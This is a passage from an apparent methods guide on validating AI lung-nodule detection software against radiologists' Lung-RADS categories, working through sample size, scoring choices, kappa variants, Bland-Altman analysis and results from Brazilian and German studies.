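| 1 | 93 | 4,650 |
| 2 | 124 | 6,200 |

These are one-sided 95% limits. The scan counts in the last column are averages, so a run of 2,950 scans has only about an even chance of containing 59 in category 4B. A hospital that wants to be 95% sure of reaching 59 should plan for about 3,600. The share of scans in category 4B may also differ locally from the 2% assumed here. In the Brazilian study, dos Santos and colleagues had eight 4B scans among 779, or 1%, and at that rate reaching 59 would take about 5,700 scans on average. They write that the software missed no category 4 scan, but their table shows one 4B scan that the software put in category 1. Later imaging of that patient showed nothing abnormal. One miss in eight is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 47%.

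The protocol also has to define a miss. If the software labels a 4B scan as 4A, the person still comes back in three months, but if it labels the scan as category 1 or 2, they come back in a year. Most programmes will care mainly about the second error.

Showing the same thing for categories 3 and 4 together takes far fewer scans. These categories make up about 15% of scans, so about 400 consecutive scans include 59 in category 3 or 4. But most of that group is category 3, so a result for the whole group is weak evidence about 4B.

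A hospital that can't read 3,000 scans can enrich its sample with suspicious scans and correct for this afterwards by weighting. Suppose an archive of 10,000 scans has 200 in category 4B and 8,400 in categories 1 and 2. The team reads all 200 of the 4B scans and a random 400 of the 8,400, so each sampled negative represents 21 scans. If the software flags 60 of the 400, the estimate for the archive is 1,260 false flags. This works only if the team samples at random within each category and records the sampling fractions. A search of old reports also finds only the 4B nodules that a radiologist noticed. Nodules that everyone overlooked are filed under category 1 or 2, and a team that rereads its random negatives may find a few.

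### Scoring nodules or scoring scans

A patient's care depends on the category of the whole scan, so a per-scan comparison suits the question most programmes have. Each person contributes one pair of categories. A per-nodule comparison checks each mark the software makes against the reader's list. It is better for finding out what goes wrong, but its totals are harder to interpret.

People with many nodules dominate a per-nodule analysis. The HANSE participant with 86 nodules counts as much as 86 people with one each, although those 86 nodules share the same lungs and scanner settings. The confidence interval will be too narrow unless it treats people as the sampled unit, for example by resampling people rather than nodules.

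Missed nodules can also drop out of the comparison. Kondrashova and colleagues compared their two products' nodule categories only on the true nodules that both had found. That is fair for comparing measurements, but the Siemens prototype had found 1,526 of the 3,345 nodules, so the comparison left out more than half of them.

Specificity, the share of negatives that the software leaves unmarked, has a different problem at nodule level. A lung doesn't contain a countable number of places without a nodule, so per-nodule specificity depends on what the investigators choose to count as a negative. *Automated detection of lung nodules and coronary artery calcium using artificial intelligence* reports per-patient and per-nodule results for one program on the same 117 scans. Kappa was 0.741 and specificity 0.708 per patient, compared with 0.419 and 0.378 per nodule. Both specificities fit a count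 of 34 true negatives, the scans that the software and the radiologists agreed were clear. Adding the 14 wrongly flagged patients gives 34 out of 48, or 0.708, and adding the 56 false marks instead gives 34 out of 90, or 0.378. False marks per scan (0.48 here) is a more meaningful figure.

In per-scan scoring, errors can cancel out. For example, a first scan might show a 7.0 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe and a 5.4 mm one in the left lower lobe. The radiologist puts them in categories 3 and 2, so the scan is a 3. The software misses the larger nodule and measures the smaller at 6.3 mm, which also makes the scan a 3. The validation records a match, although the software was wrong about both nodules. The patient correctly returns in six months, but with the wrong nodule on file. If the software finds the 7 mm nodule this time, it will look new, and a new solid nodule of that size is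 a 4A.

A similar case occurred in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a Boston study. For one patient, the software reported an 8 mm nodule in the right middle lobe, while the radiologist's report identified a 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe as the one to act on. The investigators counted this as a complete disagreement. If they had compared only baseline Lung-RADS categories, and both nodules had been solid, both would have been 4A and the scan would have counted as agreement.

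A protocol that compares results scan by scan can count a match only when the AI tool and the reference reading choose the same category and the same risk-dominant nodule. This excludes scans where they reach the same category from different nodules. The protocol then needs a rule for "same nodule", such as the same lobe and centres no more than 5 mm apart. Reporting agreement with and without the location requirement shows how many scans matched on category but not on nodule.

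### The same version, the same smallest nodule and the same rounding

Some disagreements arise only because the two sides applied different rules. According to GO2, an American lung cancer organisation, the main change in version 1.1 was to raise the limit below which a ground-glass nodule counts as category 2 from 20 mm to 30 mm. A 24 mm ground-glass nodule on a first scan is therefore a 3 under the 2014 version and a 2 under both later ones. If a hospital compares its 2017 reports with software that applies v2022, every such nodule will count as an over-call or under-call even though neither side made a mistake. A smooth, triangular solid nodule of 8.5 mm against the chest wall can also cause a disagreement, because it is category 2 under v2022 but a program that applies only the size limits will put it in 4A.

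A new study should use Lung-RADS v2022, which means converting or rereading old reports. If that isn't possible, the study can at least report its results separately for each version, as *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals* does for the 25 scans reported under version 1.0 and the 35 under 1.1. The pattern was similar in both groups, but the groups were too small to rule out a real difference.

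Labels from the American screening trial need particular care, because four of the 11 studies that Geppert and colleagues reviewed used its scans. According to *Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations*, the trial counted a first scan as positive from 4 mm in greatest diameter, while Lung-RADS does so from an average diameter of 6 mm. Anyone who reuses the trial's labels will therefore count nearly every 5 mm nodule that the software correctly puts in category 2 as a miss.

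The minimum nodule size that the software and the radiologists each report mostly affects whether a scan is category 1 or 2. A scan whose only nodule is 3 mm is category 2 if someone records the nodule and category 1 if nobody does, and the next scan is in 12 months either way. In HANSE, Aview found 64% of all nodules but 88% of those of at least 34 mm³, the volume of a 4 mm sphere, so using a 4 mm minimum for both the software and the radiologists removes many disagreements about tiny nodules. In Brazil, the software put 227 of the 423 scans that radiologists had called category 2 into category 1. Different minimum sizes would produce that pattern, though dos Santos and colleagues don't give the cause.

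A size floor can also be too high, because the threshold for category 3 can be lower on a later scan. On a first scan, no ordinary nodule under 6 mm can raise the category above 2, but on a later scan a new solid nodule reaches category 3 at 4 mm. The scoring has to follow whatever floor is chosen. The Boston investigators defined actionable nodules as generally those in category 3 or higher, yet one of their examples of a missed actionable nodule measured 2 mm.

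Rounding matters less, but it is easy to settle. The American College of Radiology wants both the axes and the mean diameter given to one decimal place. Axes of 6.1 and 5.8 mm average 5.95 mm, which rounds to 6.0 and makes a solid nodule category 3. A program that compares the unrounded 5.95 with the limit of 6 will assign category 2.

### Diameter or volume

The volume limits in Lung-RADS are the volumes of spheres with the corresponding diameters. For example, the line between categories 3 and 4A is 8 mm or 268 mm³ because a sphere 8 mm across has a volume of π/6 × 8³ ≈ 268 mm³. Most disagreement between the diameter and volume limits comes from nodules that are not round.

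A solid nodule that measures 10 by 6 by 6 mm on a first scan has a mean diameter of (10 + 6) / 2 = 8.0 mm, which puts it in category 4A, with a follow-up scan in three months. If it is a regular ellipsoid, its volume is π/6 × 10 × 6 × 6 ≈ 188 mm³, the same as a sphere about 7.1 mm across. That volume is well inside category 3, with follow-up in six months. The nodule would also be category 3 by diameter if its long axis ran from head to foot and the software measured only in the horizontal plane, where the nodule is a circle 6 mm wide. A radiologist who measured it by hand in the plane that shows its full length would call it 4A, and the validation would record an under-call by the software, even though its measurements were correct in the plane it used.

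In *Disagreement of diameter and volume measurements for pulmonary nodule size estimation*, Heuvelmans, Walter and colleagues (2018) found that volume calculated from the mean diameter exceeded the software-measured volume by 47% on average, close to the olive's 42%. An earlier abstract by the same group, *Agreement of diameter- and volume-based pulmonary nodule management* (Heuvelmans, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2014), covers 2,240 solid nodules from the Dutch-Belgian screening trial and reports average excesses above 160% for irregular and for non-spherical nodules.

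Using diameter instead of volume changed the result for nearly half the people with nodules in Milan. Milanese, Sabia and colleagues (2022), in *Volumetric Measurements in Lung Cancer Screening Reduces Unnecessary Low-Dose Computed Tomography Scans*, sorted 2,715 solid nodules in 1,583 people into three bands, with limits at 113 and 260 mm³, once using the volume measured by software and once using the volume of a sphere as wide as the nodule's longest diameter. The band differed for 1,115 nodules (41%) and 728 people (46%), and the diameter gave the higher band in all but one of those people. By measured volume, 27% of the people were above the lowest band, compared with 61% by diameter. The gap should be smaller in a Lung-RADS study, because Lung-RADS uses the mean diameter, which is never larger than the longest one. Both sets of figures came from one program's measurements of the same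 nodules, so none of the difference comes from using different readers or products.

There is a case for preferring volume to diameter. Creamer, Horst and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of volume and diameter thresholds in malignancy prediction of solid nodules*, followed 11,355 people in a London screening study. Solid nodules under 100 mm³ and solid nodules under 6 mm in long axis carried about the same cancer risk as having no nodule. The volume limit covered 71% of the people with solid nodules and the diameter limit only 40%, so volume would spare many more people an early repeat scan. A validation against Lung-RADS should still use whichever measure the hospital's radiologists use when they report, and apply it to both the AI tool's categories and the reference categories. It should also store the axes and volume of every nodule so that someone can recompute the categories with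 the other measure.

### First scans, later scans and ordinary chest CT

First scans are the easier test because the category depends only on the current image. If the software reads a later scan without the earlier one, it will treat every nodule as if it were on a first scan and put a new 5 mm solid nodule in category 2 instead of 3. Results for first and later scans should therefore be reported separately. Whether to include follow-up scans taken three or six months after a positive screen is a separate decision. Nearly everyone who has one was in category 3 or 4A last time, so a consecutive sample that includes these scans is already somewhat enriched for higher categories, and some people will appear in it twice.

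Ordinary chest CT scans are a poor substitute for screening scans, though every hospital has thousands of them. The patients may have pneumonia, a known cancer or old surgical scars, and Lung-RADS was never meant for them. The radiation dose is also usually higher, which alone can change measurements. *Detection and size quantification of pulmonary nodules in ultralow-dose versus regular-dose CT* compared the two doses in people with chronic lung disease. Of 44 nodules, four fell into a lower size class by diameter on the ultralow-dose scan, and two changed class by volume.

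Studies of routine CT also often select patients who have nodules. *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment* tested the products on 374 patients who all had at least one solid or part-solid nodule, so it can't show how often the software would flag people without nodules. The Boston study avoided this problem by using 650 consecutive non-contrast scans. The low agreement it found is good evidence about that hospital's routine chest CT but weaker evidence about a screening programme.

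### Exclusions that flatter the software

Investigators often have a sensible reason for excluding a scan, but the excluded scans are often the ones on which software does badly, and a screening programme can't turn those patients away. Geppert and colleagues note a study that excluded images the software had rejected for thick slices or poor quality. Another excluded scans showing severe scarring of the lungs, widespread widening of the airways or large collections of fluid. *Prospective evaluation of deep learning image reconstruction* excluded 12 of 40 patients from the nodule measurements because they had more than 20 nodules, mostly from tuberculosis or a related lung disease.

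Scans that the software rejects should stay in the denominator. If it rejects 40 of 1,000 scans and matches the reference category on 816 of the other 960, a paper can report 85% agreement, but the hospital will get a matching category for 82% of the people it scans. Rejected scans aren't dangerous if a radiologist reads them, but that takes up time the software was supposed to save. Creamer and colleagues handled a similar problem well. When their software could not reliably outline 144 solid nodules, they kept those nodules in the volume analysis and sized them by diameter, as a clinic following British guidelines would.

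Unexplained losses should also be checked. The Brazilian trial screened 790 people, but the software comparison covers 779, with no reason given for the other 11. The cause could be anything from lost files to failed runs. Eleven scans hardly affect overall agreement, but the study has only eight 4B scans, and the missing scans could easily include another.

### What the reporting guidelines require

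Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a paper must disclose. STARD is the general one for diagnostic accuracy studies, and its latest edition is from 2015, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*. STARD-AI extends it to studies in which the test is an AI system. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, the additions cover where the data came from, how people annotated and preprocessed them, how developers built the algorithm, evaluation on outside data, fairness and transparency. The same guide says TRIPOD+AI is for prediction models, so TRIPOD+AI would suit software that estimates a nodule's cancer risk better than software that assigns a category.

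CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging updated in 2024, comes closest to covering the choices in a Lung-RADS validation. *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology*, a review that scored papers against CLAIM, lists its items. They include the patient inclusion and exclusion criteria, the scanning protocol, the definition of the reference standard and the reason for choosing it, the variability between and within readers, the intended sample size, and the handling of missing data, so a paper that followed CLAIM would have to explain 11 missing scans.

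The FDA's non-binding guidance on detection aids, *Clinical Performance Assessment*, includes an appendix on sources of bias in retrospective reader studies.

Meeting a reporting checklist does not make a design good, since a paper can fully disclose a bad sample and still satisfy the checklist. The checklists are also general. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, a systematic review, covers 16 publications, and the specialised ones it names deal with fields such as prostate MRI, brain imaging and children's radiology. A lung screening team therefore has to write its own entries under CLAIM's general headings. Under the reference standard, for instance, it would write "Lung-RADS v2022, solid nodules from 4 mm, mean diameter in any plane, rounded to one decimal", and under the index test it would give the same details for the software, with its release number.

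## Calculating agreement from one table of results

Readers can check a published kappa only if they have the counts behind it. Dos Santos and colleagues published a full cross-table of the radiologists' categories against the software's, so their Brazilian study is a good one to work through by hand. Depending on the scoring method, the table gives 47% or 81% agreement and a kappa from 0.31 to 0.62.

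The scans come from BRELT 1, a Brazilian screening trial that enrolled current and former heavy smokers aged 55 to 74 in 2013 and 2014. The reference for the 779 scans is the two radiologists' blinded consensus under Lung-RADS 1.1. Ivan Drokin, one of the software's developers, co-wrote the study. The radiologist who later reviewed the software's output listed 39 nodules over 6 mm that the software had missed, 62% of them subsolid (ground-glass or part-solid). The radiologist also listed 86 nodules that the software had outlined badly, nearly all of them solid.

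Each row of the table below holds the scans that the radiologists put in one category, and the columns show which category the software put them in.

| Radiologists | Software: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4A | 4B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 209 |
| 2 | 227 | 70 | 92 | 28 | 6 | 423 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 57 | 23 | 5 | 95 |
| 4A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 36 | 5 | 42 |
| 4B and 4X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
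| Total | 431 | 76 | 153 | 94 | 25 | 779 |

The radiologists put two scans in 4X, a category the software never used. Both are in the 4B row here because 4B and 4X lead to the same next steps. The software classified one as 4A and the other as 4B.

The matches lie on the diagonal and total 198 + 70 + 57 + 36 + 7 = 368 scans, or 47%. Dos Santos and colleagues don't give this figure. They summarize the category comparison with Kendall's tau-b, which is 0.590. This rank correlation measures whether scans that the radiologists placed higher on the scale also tend to be higher on the software's scale, but it doesn't require the categories to match. A program that put every category 1 scan in 2, every 2 in 3, every 3 in 4A and every 4A in 4B would have a perfect tau-b of 1 on those scans without assigning any of them the correct category.

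### Kappa and its weighted forms

Some of the 368 matches would have happened even if the software had assigned its categories at random, as long as it used each one as often as it did. Kappa subtracts these:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matches and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The radiologists put 209 of the 779 scans in category 1 and the software put 431 there, so chance would produce 209 × 431 / 779 ≈ 116 matches in that category. The same calculation gives 41 matches for category 2, 19 for category 3, 5 for 4A and fewer than one for 4B. The total is 181 matches, so pₑ is 181 / 779, or about 23%.

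κ = (0.472 − 0.232) / (1 − 0.232) = 0.31

This version treats all disagreements alike. If the radiologists call a scan 4B, the software loses as much by calling it 4A as by calling it 1. Weighted kappa instead attaches a penalty d to each disagreement and compares the total penalty with the total that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (Σ d × observed count) / (Σ d × count expected by chance)

Linear weights penalize a disagreement by the number of steps between the two categories, and quadratic weights penalize it by the square of that number. *An Ordinal Regression Framework for a Deep Learning Based Severity Assessment* (2024), a paper on grading chest X-rays, gives the formula with a weight for every pair of categories. If those weights give full credit for a match and partial credit for a near miss, the result is the same as with penalties.

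Of the 411 disagreements in the Brazilian table, 356 are one step apart, 41 are two steps apart, 11 are three and 3 are four.

Linear: 356 + 2 × 41 + 3 × 11 + 4 × 3 = 483, against 915 by chance, so κ = 1 − 483/915 = 0.47

Quadratic: 356 + 4 × 41 + 9 × 11 + 16 × 3 = 667, against 1,747 by chance, so κ = 1 − 667/1,747 = 0.62

The three kappas differ so much because 87% of the disagreements are one step apart. Unweighted kappa counts these as full disagreements. Under quadratic weights, the penalty is 1 point for a one-step disagreement and 16 for calling a category 1 scan 4B, so software that is mostly off by one step scores well.

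Studies also commonly shorten the scale in one of two ways before calculating agreement. Van Riel and colleagues merged categories 1 and 2 when comparing readers, since both lead to a scan in 12 months, and used linear weights. Dos Santos and colleagues reduced the scale to negative (1 and 2) and positive (3 and 4) and published a kappa of 0.535. Of the 779 scans, 632 match and 463 would be expected to match by chance, so kappa is (632 − 463) / (779 − 463) = 0.535, as published.

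| How the scale is divided | Percent agreement | Unweighted kappa | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4A, 4B | 47% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 1 and 2 together, 3, 4A, 4B | 77% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Negative, positive | 81% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Merging categories 1 and 2 removes 228 disagreements that make no difference to any patient, yet the quadratic kappa falls from 0.62 to 0.58. The merger cuts the observed penalty by 45%, from 667 to 369, but it cuts the penalty expected by chance by 49%, from 1,747 to 884, because randomly assigned categories can't be as far apart on a shorter scale. A hospital that picked its statistic after seeing the results could report any figure in the table without saying anything false, so the protocol has to specify the scale and weights.

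The totals along the edges of the table also limit how high kappa can go. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the largest kappa that the two sides' totals allow. The Brazilian radiologists put 423 scans in category 2 and the software put 76 there, so at most 76 could match. Adding up the maximum for every category gives 432 possible matches and a highest possible unweighted kappa of 0.42. The kappa of 0.31 looks much better against 0.42 than against 1. However, the limit is low because the software often put category 2 scans in category 1, so it doesn't justify the software's low agreement.

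### Scoring disagreements by the change in follow-up

The software classified 227 category 2 scans as category 1, which accounts for 55% of all disagreements. These disagreements would not change follow-up dates, because both categories have the same follow-up interval.

Van Riel and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each disagreement by the difference between the two follow-up intervals. They called a difference of up to six months minor and one of nine months or more (category 1 or 2 against 4A or 4B) substantial. Kim and colleagues used the same rule in South Korea and also grouped 4B with 4X. Applied to the Brazilian table, it gives these counts:

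| Difference in follow-up | Scans | Software sooner | Software later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 596 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 6 months | 141 | 128 | 13 |
| 9 months or more | 42 | 41 | 1 |

So the software and the radiologists would have given 77% of people the same next appointment, and for 5% the difference was large. Excluding swaps between categories 1 and 2 also reverses the main direction of the errors. In the five-category table, the software under-called 241 scans and over-called 170, which suggests that it tends to miss findings. Without those swaps, it under-called 14 and over-called 169.

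The rule is weaker at the top of the scale. It treats a disagreement between categories 3 and 4B as minor because further tests happen at once for 4B and after six months for 3. But the follow-up for category 3 is another low-dose scan, while for 4B it may be a biopsy. Five Brazilian scans fall into this group, all over-calls. A hospital worried about unnecessary biopsies could reasonably count such disagreements as substantial, provided it decides this in advance.

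A hospital can also assign a penalty to each kind of error. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations from more than 70 specialists in medical image analysis, notes that weighted kappa is the usual choice for ordered categories because users can set different penalties for different mistakes. But it generally recommends a less familiar measure called expected cost, which is the average penalty per case, using penalties the user sets.

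One way to weight disagreements is by months of follow-up. If 4B counts as zero months, the Brazilian software would have brought people back a total of 1,077 months too early and 81 months too late. Linear and quadratic weights treat early and late follow-up alike, but few clinicians would. If a hospital decided that a month's delay was ten times as bad as returning a month early, the delays would add 810 points and the early appointments 1,077, together about 2.4 points per scan. Any such factor is arbitrary, but stating it lets readers challenge it.

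### Over-calls and under-calls

Software that sorts scans into positive and negative can make two kinds of error, false positives and false negatives, and a single kappa combines them. The Brazilian table can be reduced to four numbers.

| | Software negative | Software positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists negative | 496 | 136 | 632 |
| Radiologists positive | 11 | 136 | 147 |
| Total | 507 | 272 | 779 |

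The software flagged 136 of the 632 scans that the radiologists called negative, and it missed 11 of the 147 that they called positive. (It is a coincidence that the numbers of correct and wrong flags are both 136.) Four percentages follow, which dos Santos and colleagues give with 95% confidence intervals:

- Sensitivity, the share of positives that the software flagged, is 136/147 = 92.5% (87% to 96.2%).
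- Specificity, the share of negatives that it left alone, is 496/632 = 78.5% (75.1% to 81.6%).
- Positive predictive value, the share of flags that the radiologists upheld, is 136/272 = 50% (43.9% to 56.1%).
- Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged scans that the radiologists also called negative, is 496/507 = 97.8% (96.2% to 98.9%).

The text of the paper doesn't always match its tables. It gives the positive predictive value as 50% in one place and 56.1% in another. The counts support 50%, and 56.1% is the upper end of the confidence interval, so someone probably copied the wrong number. The statement that the software missed no category 4 scan also conflicts with the cross-table, where the software put one 4B scan in category 1. The other ten under-calls were all scans that the radiologists put in category 3.

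The software flagged 272 scans and the radiologists flagged 147, so at least 125 disagreements were unavoidable and kappa could not exceed 0.60. There were 147 disagreements in total, so most were scans that only the software flagged.

Moving the dividing line changes the percentages again. The study's methods also mention comparing category 4 with everything below it, and the cross-table has the counts. The software put 50 of the radiologists' 52 category 4 scans in category 4, a sensitivity of 96%, but it also put 69 other scans there. Agreement rises from 81% to 91%, but kappa is 0.54, almost the same as with the line between categories 2 and 3. Only 42% of the software's category 4 calls matched the radiologists' reading.

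The word "sensitivity" suggests that the radiologists were right. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) therefore reserves it for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. For other comparisons, it recommends calling the same fractions positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement. A consensus of two thoracic radiologists is arguably the best available method for deciding a Lung-RADS category, but it isn't the best method for deciding who has cancer, so a paper that reports 92.5% sensitivity should add "for category 3 or above" every time.

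The FDA also warns that these agreement figures depend on whose results are used as the reference. The software flagged 92.5% of the scans that radiologists called positive, but radiologists called only 50% of the software's flagged scans positive. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure as "agreement on positive scans".

Overall agreement does not distinguish missed positives from false positives. The FDA gives an example of two tests that each agree with the comparison method for 96.5% of 572 people. Test A misses 19 of 59 positives, while Test B misses 1 of 41. The agency therefore discourages reporting overall agreement or kappa alone, and asks for the four counts in the table and the positive and negative percent agreement with their confidence intervals.

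### The same software with a different mix of scans

Kappa also depends on how many of the scans are positive, even when the software performs exactly as before. Biswas (2016), in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, a paper by an FDA statistician, gives the relationship. If p is the share of scans that the reference calls positive, Se the sensitivity, Sp the specificity and q the share that the software flags, her formula simplifies to:

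κ = 2p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1) / (p + q − 2pq), where q = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Putting in the Brazilian sensitivity and specificity, 92.5% and 78.5%, and changing only p gives:

| Share of positive scans | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 0.24 |
| 15% (the American College of Radiology's estimate for screening) | 81% | 0.48 |
| 19% (the Brazilian study) | 81% | 0.54 |
| 50% | 85% | 0.71 |
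| 75% (the set that van Riel and colleagues used) | 89% | 0.71 |

When few scans are positive, chance agreement is high, because two raters who each call most scans negative will often match by accident. At 5% positive scans, chance would produce 72% agreement, so the observed 79% is only a small improvement. Kowalska and colleagues show the same effect with two examiners who judged the left eyes of 60 dogs before breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 eyes, but kappa was 0.18 because both had passed nearly every dog. When the researchers split the same 53 matches evenly between passes and failures, kappa rose to 0.77.

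The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity carry over from one sample to the other, which an enriched sample can't guarantee.

Kappa can also rank two programs the wrong way round for screening. Biswas compares a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity with one that has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. When 10% of scans are positive, the first has a kappa of 0.40 and the second 0.53. Among 1,000 scans, however, the second would miss 20 of the 100 positives and the first only 10. The first has the lower kappa because it raises more false alarms (180 against 90), and these affect kappa more than the misses do when nine out of ten scans are negative. In another of her examples, a test that catches 70% of positives and one that catches 99% have the same kappa, 0.45.

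The full category scale has the same problem. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, kappa is higher when readers use all the categories about equally often. Van Riel's readers, who had equal numbers of scans from four groups of categories, reached an average linear kappa of 0.67 with one another. The Brazilian software's linear kappa against its radiologists is 0.53, which looks clearly worse. But reweighting the Brazilian rows to give each of those four groups a quarter of the scans raises it to 0.72, which looks slightly better. Neither comparison is reliable, because the readers and scans were different and only ten Brazilian scans are in the top row of the scale. Still, a change of 0.19 from case mix alone is larger than most differences between products that anyone would want to detect.

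### What "moderate" and "substantial" mean

Many papers translate kappa into a word. Dos Santos and colleagues call 0.535 "moderate" agreement, in line with the best-known scale, by the statisticians Landis and Koch. McHugh later proposed a stricter scale for health care. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how clinicians read blood-flow tracings, sets out both. Applied to the four ways of scoring the Brazilian table, they give:

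| Scoring | Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five categories, unweighted | 0.31 | Fair | Minimal |
| Five categories, linear weights | 0.47 | Moderate | Weak |
| Negative or positive | 0.54 | Moderate | Weak |
| Five categories, quadratic weights | 0.62 | Substantial | Moderate |

Agreement on the same 779 scans can therefore be called anything from "minimal" to "substantial". According to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, McHugh argues for stricter labels because calling 61% agreement "substantial" may mislead in a clinical laboratory, where a 40% error rate would be serious. The concern is fair, but the argument treats kappa as percent agreement. In the Brazilian table, a kappa of 0.54 goes with 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.62 with 47%.

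Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary and want authors to give the confidence interval and their own interpretation beside the number.

### Agreement on size

Because categories can hide large measurement errors and magnify small ones, validation studies that have both sets of diameters should also compare them directly, usually with a Bland-Altman analysis. It takes three steps:

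1. For each nodule, subtract the radiologist's diameter from the software's.
2. Average the differences. The result is the bias, which is positive if the software tends to measure larger.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the differences, and take the bias plus and minus 1.96 times that figure. These are the limits of agreement, and about 95% of differences should fall between them.

Suppose the bias is 0.4 mm and the standard deviation is 0.8 mm. The limits of agreement are then −1.2 mm and 2.0 mm. If a radiologist measures a solid nodule at 6.5 mm, the software could measure it at 5.3 to 8.5 mm, a range that covers categories 2, 3 and 4A on a first scan. Correcting the bias would help, but the software's measurements could still differ from the radiologist's by 1.6 mm in either direction.

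Researchers also plot each difference against the average of the two measurements. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing medical AI, explains that if the differences drift away from zero as the values grow, the bias is proportional to size, and one pair of limits for all nodules will mislead. *Understanding Bland Altman analysis* (Giavarina, 2015) notes that researchers can instead plot the differences as percentages, which often suits nodules of very different sizes.

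Papers more often report a correlation, which tends to make agreement look better than it is. Zacharias and Svahn (2024), in *Interobserver Variability in Manual Versus Semi-Automatic CT Assessments*, had three radiologists measure 26 small solid nodules by hand and then with software that drew an outline they could edit. The average correlation between readers was 0.91 by hand, but after rounding to the nearest millimetre, the three readers' sizes differed for 17 of the 26 nodules. With the software, the correlation was 0.97 and the sizes differed for nine. The Bland-Altman plots also showed that one radiologist tended to measure smaller than the other two, which a correlation can't show.

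The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has a related weakness. It is roughly the share of the variation in a set of measurements that comes from real differences between nodules, so a wide range of nodule sizes raises it. In *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment*, two products had ICCs of 0.93 and 0.89 against radiology reports, on nodules that one of the products measured at 4 to 37 mm. If the true sizes in such a sample had a standard deviation of 6 mm, an ICC of 0.93 would be compatible with limits of agreement of about 4.6 mm either side of the bias. That would be far too wide for Lung-RADS, where category 3 for a solid nodule on a first scan spans only 2 mm.

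Real limits can be nearly that wide relative to the categories. In *Determination of the optimum definition of growth evaluation for indeterminate pulmonary nodules*, two radiologists measured 14 nodules with the same semi-automatic program, and their limits of agreement for mean diameter were −2.9 mm and 2.6 mm. With only 14 nodules, each limit could easily be off by a millimetre. These measurement differences also affected the readers' judgements of growth. Using the Lung-RADS rule, an increase of more than 1.5 mm in diameter, they agreed on only nine of the 14 nodules, with a kappa of 0.05. Using a 25% increase in volume, they agreed on 12, with a kappa of 0.70.

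Bland-Altman limits describe how far two measurements differ, but Giavarina stresses that they don't show how much difference is acceptable. Researchers have to decide that beforehand on clinical grounds. For Lung-RADS, the width of the categories is a natural starting point, though even with limits of 0.5 mm either way, the two measurements would put some nodules near a boundary in different categories.

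Dos Santos and colleagues published no paired diameters, so nobody can run this analysis on the Brazilian scans. It would be most useful for the 92 scans that the radiologists put in category 2 and the software put in category 3. If the software measured the same nodules as the radiologists but made them a few tenths of a millimetre larger, a small correction might remove most of those over-calls. If it marked blood vessels or scars as nodules, correcting its measurements would not help.

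## What studies comparing software with radiologists found

Dos Santos and colleagues published enough counts to score their results in several ways. Most teams publish one or two figures, each based on its own choice of scans, reference reading and statistic. The HANSE comparison is the most useful for a hospital choosing software, because Kondrashova and colleagues ran two products on the same scans and then looked into why the categories were wrong.

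### Two products on the same German scans

The team drew 946 first-round scans at random from those taken at Hannover Medical School between July 2021 and July 2022. One radiologist read each scan, then switched on Aview, rejected its false marks and corrected any outline or nodule type that looked wrong. A second radiologist reviewed the scans in categories 3 and 4, and any differences were settled in a conference. This final reading was the reference for both Aview and the Siemens prototype, which processed the same scans later. The table gives the share of people for whom the software and the reference reading gave exactly the same Lung-RADS 1.1 category, with kappa in brackets.

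| Comparison | All 946 people | Categories 1 and 2 | Categories 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aview and final reading | 75% (0.55) | 76% (0.53) | 60% (0.40) |
| Siemens prototype and final reading | 55% (0.33) | 55% (0.28) | 60% (0.41) |
| Aview and Siemens prototype | 62% (0.45) | 64% (0.41) | 54% (0.45) |

Aview looks much better overall, but its whole lead comes from people in categories 1 and 2. Among people in categories 3 and 4, both products matched the final reading 60% of the time. That group was small. Kondrashova and colleagues list the causes of 26 wrong scores for each product in this group. If those are the 40% that didn't match, the group had about 65 people, and a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 71% would fit this result. The equal figures are therefore weak evidence that the products are equally good on suspicious scans.

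Incorporation bias probably explains part of Aview's lead in the lower categories. The radiologist could accept a 3 mm nodule that only Aview marked into the final reading, but one that only the Siemens prototype marked counted as a false mark. The bias can't explain all of the difference between the programs, though. The prototype made 305 false marks of 113 mm³ or more, the size at which a solid nodule reaches category 3, while Aview made 105. The first radiologist had read every scan before seeing Aview's marks and is unlikely to have overlooked hundreds of real nodules that large.

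Both products also missed nodules of that size. Of the 282 in the final reading, Aview missed 48 and the prototype missed 80. Both missed one solid nodule of 1,898 mm³, about the volume of a ball 15 mm across. Aview also missed a lesion three times as large, which a biopsy showed to be an adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer.

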